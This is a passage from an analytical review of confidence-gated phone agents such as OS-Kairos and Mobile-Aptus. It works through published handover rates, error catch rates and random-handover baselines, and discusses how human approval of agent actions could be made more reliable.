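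Their prompts took the facts from a separate record of what the agent had done, which avoids the misleading green ticks in the browser study. A phone agent's software could likewise read the total from the checkout page and show, "This order costs $79. You asked for under $50."

Showing the relevant part of the screen has weaker support. In the browser study, it helped people find errors faster, but they caught the same number. A picture of only the Pay button could make things worse by narrowing the user's attention further. The image should at least include the item and the price.

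Asking the person to choose the action, rather than approve one, might also help. OS-Kairos lets the person supply the next action, so there is no "Approve" button to press out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. Hiding the proposed tap would avoid this, but the person would have to work out the step themselves. None of the studies above compared showing the proposed tap with hiding it.

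The evidence for giving people more time is indirect. In the programming study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the undetected error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but fixing an error itself takes time. Nobody in these studies had to wait before answering. A developer can still make sure that an unanswered question never counts as approval.

Fewer stops save time, but it is less clear whether they make people more careful. The decline after 50 prompts suggests that they do, but Yan's participants caught no more errors when the number of questions fell from 18 to 10. Letting users undo actions is another way to reduce stops. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together, and on 112 routine tasks it needed fewer interactions without lowering the success rate. A phone agent could do the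 same with a draft message or a shopping cart, but not with a message it has already sent.

Planted errors could keep users alert, at least briefly. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 undetected errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the undetected error. The second group had only six people. After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, their success with undetected errors rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase.

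A developer can also measure how often users catch errors by occasionally changing the text of a prompt, as in the test with 1,053 testers, and making sure that approving it does nothing. If users catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, which is precise enough for setting a threshold. At one planted error per 50 stops, planting 100 would take 5,000 stops across all users and add 2% to their interruptions.

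## What gated phone agents have achieved in tests

In a test on recordings, a handover never fails, because the recorded correct action replaces the agent's own. An agent that asked for help at every step would therefore complete 100% of tasks, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on Mobile-Aptus. Its catch rate would also be 100%, but its handover precision on the OS-Kairos data would be 28.60%, because GPT-4o graded only that share of steps as needing help.

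A task success rate from such a test therefore means little without the number of handovers. When Cheng and colleagues trained gated versions of other models, Qwen2-VL-2B completed 85.09% of tasks and the larger Qwen2-VL-7B completed 76.40%. The smaller model may have learned the tasks better, or it may just have asked a person more often.

### OS-Kairos and Mobile-Aptus on the same tasks

OS-Kairos and Mobile-Aptus both start from OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, and both have results on the OS-Kairos recordings.

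| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps right | Handovers per task | Handover precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, untrained on this data | 14.29% | 61.36% | 0 | – |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, fine-tuned without a gate | 55.90% | 84.78% | 0 | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned without a gate | 62.11% | 85.83% | 0 | – |
| Mobile-Aptus | 68.32% | 88.62% | 1.06 | 84.83% |
| OS-Kairos | 88.20% | 95.90% | 1.59 | 70.75% |

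OS-Kairos's task completion rate was 74 percentage points higher than the untrained agent's, and Mobile-Aptus's was 54 points higher. Fine-tuned agents are a fairer comparison, because the recordings behind the confidence scores also contain the correct actions, and a developer could use those to train an agent that never interrupts anyone. OS-Kairos beat the fine-tuned OS-Atlas-Pro-7B by 32 points, or one more completed task for every five handovers. Mobile-Aptus beat the same agent by 12 points, or one more task for every eight or nine handovers, and the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B by only 6 points, or one more for every 17.

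The 88.20% task success rate is also the best of four results. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with different shares of the recordings kept for testing, and the lowest result was 76.19%. That run had the most training data, so much of the spread probably comes from which tasks were in the test.

### How many errors each gate caught

The catch rates given earlier, roughly 92% for OS-Kairos and 74% for Mobile-Aptus, are calculated from published numbers. OS-Kairos made the wrong handover decision at 13.13% of steps and Mobile-Aptus at 11.38%. The number of those mistakes that were unnecessary questions follows from each agent's precision and the share of steps it handed over. The remaining mistakes were misses, where the agent acted alone but should have asked.

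Dividing the handovers per task by the average task length gives a simple estimate of the share of steps handed over. The 200 test recordings contain 1,054 screens, or about 5.3 each. On that basis, OS-Kairos handed over 30% of steps and Mobile-Aptus 20%, and their catch rates were roughly 83% and 67%.

Another published figure contradicts this result. According to Cheng and colleagues, 96.44% of the steps that OS-Kairos carried out alone needed no help. With 30% of steps handed over, that figure would have been about 94%. If h is the share handed over, the precision figures and the 86.87% of right decisions must satisfy

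0.7075 × h + 0.9644 × (1 − h) = 0.8687

This gives h = 37%, which agrees with the 37.28% that Cheng and colleagues report directly. The difference probably arises because the last screen of each recording only shows the finished task. Excluding those 200 screens leaves 854 steps, or 4.27 per task. OS-Kairos then hands over 37% of steps (1.59 per task), and Mobile-Aptus hands over 25% (1.06 per task).

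The corrected calculation gives these results.

| Per 1,000 steps | OS-Kairos | Mobile-Aptus |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 373 | 249 |
| Handovers that were needed | 264 | 211 |
| Handovers that were not needed | 109 | 38 |
| Steps that needed help but got none | 22 | 76 |
| Catch rate | 92% | 74% |

In both columns, about 29% of steps needed help, as expected, because both agents had the same labels. A step counts as needing help if GPT-4o graded the action below 4, which is not quite the same as the action being wrong.

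Mobile-Aptus makes 124 fewer handovers per 1,000 steps but misses 54 more steps that needed help. If the person corrects every error, this is worthwhile only when a miss does less harm than about 2.3 handovers. A wrong tap on a filter menu might do less harm than that, but a message to the wrong person does far more.

### What the threshold changes

Handovers could explain most of OS-Kairos's improvement in step success, from 61.36% to 95.90%. The agent handed over 37.3% of steps, so nearly every handover would have to replace an error to account for the full 34.5-point rise. But only 71% of the handovers were needed by GPT-4o's grades, which suggests that training also improved the agent's actions.

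Results at a lower threshold are firmer evidence that the agent's own actions improved. At a threshold of 2, the agent hands over a step only when it gives its action a score of 1. OS-Kairos then handed over 19.01% of steps, or 0.81 per task, and got 81.69% of steps right, 20.3 points more than the untrained agent. Each handover can correct only one step, so handovers account for at most 19 of those points, and the rest must come from better actions by the agent.

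Comparing the two thresholds also shows how well the score separates correct actions from wrong ones. OS-Kairos gave a 2 or a 3 to about 18.3% of steps. When it carried out those steps itself, step success dropped by 14.2 points, so about 78% of those actions were wrong. Of the actions it scored 4 or 5, about 6.5% were wrong. If the actions it scored 1 were also wrong 78% of the time, the agent would get about 67% of all steps right without help. Training on its own actions would then have raised its unaided step success by five or six points, compared with 23 points for ordinary fine-tuning.

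At the lower threshold, OS-Kairos completed 55.28% of tasks, no better than the 55.90% that the fine-tuned agent completed without asking a person. The confidence score detected errors well, but with fewer than one handover per task, too many errors still got through.

Cheng and colleagues note that the share of correct handover decisions stays about the same at every threshold. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the definition of needing help changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 2, only actions that GPT-4o graded 1 count as needing help, and these make up 16.54% of steps. So if the agent carries out a wrong action that GPT-4o graded 3, the test counts the decision to act alone as correct.

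The five-point scale adds little at a fixed threshold. A version of OS-Kairos without the adjustable score made the right handover decision at 86.99% of steps and completed 82.61% of tasks. This version's main drawback is that the user can't make it ask more or less often.

### Would random handovers do as well?

Because every handover in these tests succeeds, even random ones improve the results. If an agent gets a share p of steps right alone and hands over a random share h, its step success becomes

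p + h × (1 − p)

OS-Kairos handed 37% of steps to a person and got 95.90% of steps right. If the untrained OS-Atlas-Pro-7B handed over the same share at random, it would get about 76% right. Better actions explain only a few points of the difference, so OS-Kairos's confidence score clearly detects errors.

The fine-tuned OS-Atlas-Pro-7B is a harder comparison for the gated agents. The last column below applies the same formula to it, using each gated agent's handover rate. The values are calculated, since neither paper ran this test.

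| Data | Gated agent | Steps handed over | Steps right, measured | Fine-tuned agent with random handovers, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Kairos | OS-Kairos | 37% | 95.9% | 90.5% |
| OS-Kairos | Mobile-Aptus | 25% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| AITZ | OS-Kairos | 62% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
| AITZ | Mobile-Aptus | 58% | 85.8% | 82.5% |
| Meta-GUI | OS-Kairos | 75% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Meta-GUI | Mobile-Aptus | 75% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

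OS-Kairos keeps a five-point lead on its own data, where Mobile-Aptus has no advantage, and neither agent has a meaningful advantage on Meta-GUI. Confidence scores can still be useful, but a weak agent with good scores may do only about as well as a better agent without them. The natural next step would be to fine-tune the agent's actions first and then train a gate on the remaining errors, although this would require new labels for the fine-tuned agent.

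The handover shares outside the OS-Kairos data depend on estimates of task length. Of AITZ's 18,643 steps, *See, Think, Act* (2025) lists 13,919 as training steps, which leaves 4,724 for testing. The published success rates are consistent with 506 test tasks, so a task has about 9.3 steps. Meta-GUI's test set has 1,923 screens and 336 distinct requests, or 5.7 screens per request. The resulting handover share of 75% for Meta-GUI is rough, but step success there rose by 73 points, which would hardly be possible with many fewer handovers.

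Task success on AITZ is low despite this help. OS-Kairos received the correct action 5.78 times per task and completed 24.51% of tasks, while Mobile-Aptus received it 5.42 times and completed 20.95%. The fine-tuned agent completed 11.15% alone. Tasks have more than nine steps, so even with 87.5% step success, most contain at least one error. On Meta-GUI, where tasks are shorter, OS-Kairos completed 87.71% and Mobile-Aptus 88.33%, compared with 57.29% for the fine-tuned agent.

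On AndroidControl, the most varied of the four datasets, Mobile-Aptus completed 40.12% of tasks, with 2.75 handovers per task. OS-Kairos made 2.93 handovers per task and got 79.78% of steps right, compared with 75.81% for Mobile-Aptus. The test set has about 5.5 screens per task, so both agents handed over at least half of the steps, and perhaps nearly two-thirds if the final screens need no action. The best agent without a gate, GUI-owl-7B, completed 20.05% of tasks with no special training.

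Errors in the recordings may make the gates look more effective than they are. AITZ is a cleaned selection from an older dataset, AITW. In *AMEX* (2024), human annotators checked some of AITW's test answers and sometimes judged both the recorded action and an agent's different action to be correct. In such cases, a test based on the recording counts the agent's action as an error, so a handover appears to correct a mistake the agent didn't make. The cleaning that produced AITZ should have removed some of these problems, but probably not all.

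### Results on live phones

Wu and colleagues also ran Mobile-Aptus on the 50-instruction live test in which a person took over when OS-Kairos handed over control. The instructions came from the OS-Kairos data, and each attempt could last at most ten steps.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Handovers per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 13 of 50 (26%) | 0 | 359 |
| Mobile-Aptus | 31 of 50 (62%) | 0.64 | 246 |
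| OS-Kairos | 35 of 50 (70%) | 0.96 | 265 |

The live test is better evidence than the recordings that a gate can help, because the person's action had to work on the phone and the agent had to continue from the screen that followed. OS-Kairos completed 22 more tasks than the agent it started from, with 48 handovers, and Mobile-Aptus completed 18 more with 32. That is about two handovers per extra task in both cases. But the live test didn't include a fine-tuned agent without a gate, so some of the improvement may come from training.

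The test is too small to rank the two gated agents. They differ by four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing true success rates of 70% and 62% would take about 550 tasks per agent. Wu and colleagues argue that the numbers of handovers and steps are more informative than task success for agents that can ask for help. But an agent that never asked would have the fewest handovers, so these numbers are informative only together with success.

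Both agents asked for help about half as often in live tests as on the recordings. OS-Kairos handed over 18% of its steps, down from 37%, and Mobile-Aptus handed over 13%, down from 25%. Neither paper explains the difference. The 50 live instructions may have been easier than average, or live runs may contain more screens where the agent is highly confident, including screens it reached by mistake. Recordings alone are therefore not a reliable way to predict how often an agent will interrupt its users.

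### Results on unfamiliar data

To see how the gates cope with new screens, Wu and colleagues trained both agents on the OS-Kairos data and ran them on AITZ.

| Agent | Handovers per AITZ task, trained on AITZ | Handovers per AITZ task, trained on OS-Kairos data |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Kairos | 5.78 (62% of steps) | 6.42 (69% of steps) |
| Mobile-Aptus | 5.42 (58% of steps) | 5.18 (55% of steps) |

Mobile-Aptus concludes that its agent adapts better than OS-Kairos because it asks less. It also attributes OS-Kairos's extra questions to overconfidence, although an overconfident agent would ask too rarely. Asking more is reasonable for an agent on unfamiliar screens, where it probably makes more mistakes. Mobile-Aptus asked slightly less often than the version trained on AITZ, which could mean that it avoided unnecessary questions or that it missed more errors. The paper reports no success rate,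 precision or catch rate for this test, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

Cheng and colleagues reported task success in their transfer tests, but not how many handovers it took. A version of OS-Kairos trained on Meta-GUI completed 83.85% of the tasks in the OS-Kairos data, almost as many as the version trained on that data. It also completed 29.05% of AITZ tasks, more than the version trained on AITZ. They suggest that more complex training data makes the agent generalise better, but the agent may simply have asked for help often. On Meta-GUI, it learned from data in which about three-quarters of its steps led to a handover, and in one example it asked at nearly every step. If it did the same on other data, it would have received the correct action most of the time.

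### What a sound test needs

A convincing test would compare the gate with random handovers at the same rate. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for agents on desktop computers. A small open model works until its uncertainty is high, then passes the rest of the task to Claude Opus 5. The uncertainty score measures whether the small model's internal state is closer to its past failures or its past successes. Across four small models, agents completed 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points more tasks with the gate than with random handovers.

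In that test, even random handovers closed 37% to 69% of the gap between the small model alone and Claude Opus 5 on every task, while the gate closed 75% to 102%. Without the random baseline, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the score. Wang and colleagues ran the tasks live and paid for a fallible helper, which avoids the main weakness of recordings, but their test didn't include phones or people.

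Fixed rules are another necessary baseline because they are easy to implement and predictable. A rule of asking before all typing would clearly fail. On the OS-Kairos data, the untrained agent got 62.46% of taps and 63.12% of typed text right, so this rule would find errors no more often than asking at random. A rule based on progress through the task might do much better. GPT-4o's high grades cluster at routine steps such as opening an app, so a developer could let the agent do those alone and ask later in the task. If such a rule caught as many errors as a trained score with the same number of questions, there would be little reason to train the score.

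The test should also use ordinary users instead of recorded answers. Suppose people corrected 60% of the errors OS-Kairos showed them, close to the best rate in the studies of human oversight. If the trained agent gets 67% of steps right by itself, step success would be about 84% instead of 95.90%. The fine-tuned agent does about as well, at 84.78%, without interrupting anyone.

An agent should also hand over different steps when its helper is imperfect. Lin and colleagues explain that deferring wherever the model is most uncertain isn't the best policy, because the other decision-maker may be no better there. Help is worth most before an action that can't be undone. Recorded tests don't show the effect of either the helper's mistakes or the timing of its help.

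Some of the test apps should be absent from the training data. Cheng and colleagues split their recordings at random, so the same dozen or so apps appear in both the training and test sets. This problem was worse in the older AITW data, which is so repetitive that *Android in the Zoo* (2024) describes AITW's training and test sets as almost identically distributed. AndroidControl already has separate test sections for unseen apps, unseen categories and unseen tasks. Wu and colleagues give one combined result, but they could report the results and handovers for each section without making new recordings.

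Finally, the test should start from a strong current agent. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B dates from 2024, and Qwen3-VL-8B already completed 43% of the OS-Kairos tasks with no special training. The published rates for newer agents are consistent with a total of 200 tasks and the other rates with 161, so comparisons between the two groups are approximate. A better agent makes fewer errors, so a larger share of its questions are unnecessary. OS-Kairos asked at about 15% of the steps where it needed no help, and Mobile-Aptus at about 5%. The table shows what would happen if these rates and the catch rates stayed the same for an agent that needed help at only 5% of steps.

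| Over ten steps | OS-Kairos's rates | Mobile-Aptus's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Handovers that were needed | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Handover precision | 24% | 43% |

With a strong agent, the higher catch rate would mean one extra interruption in every ten-step task and one more error caught in about every eleven tasks. The actual rates would probably vary by agent, since a strong model's errors may be harder to recognise than a weak model's.
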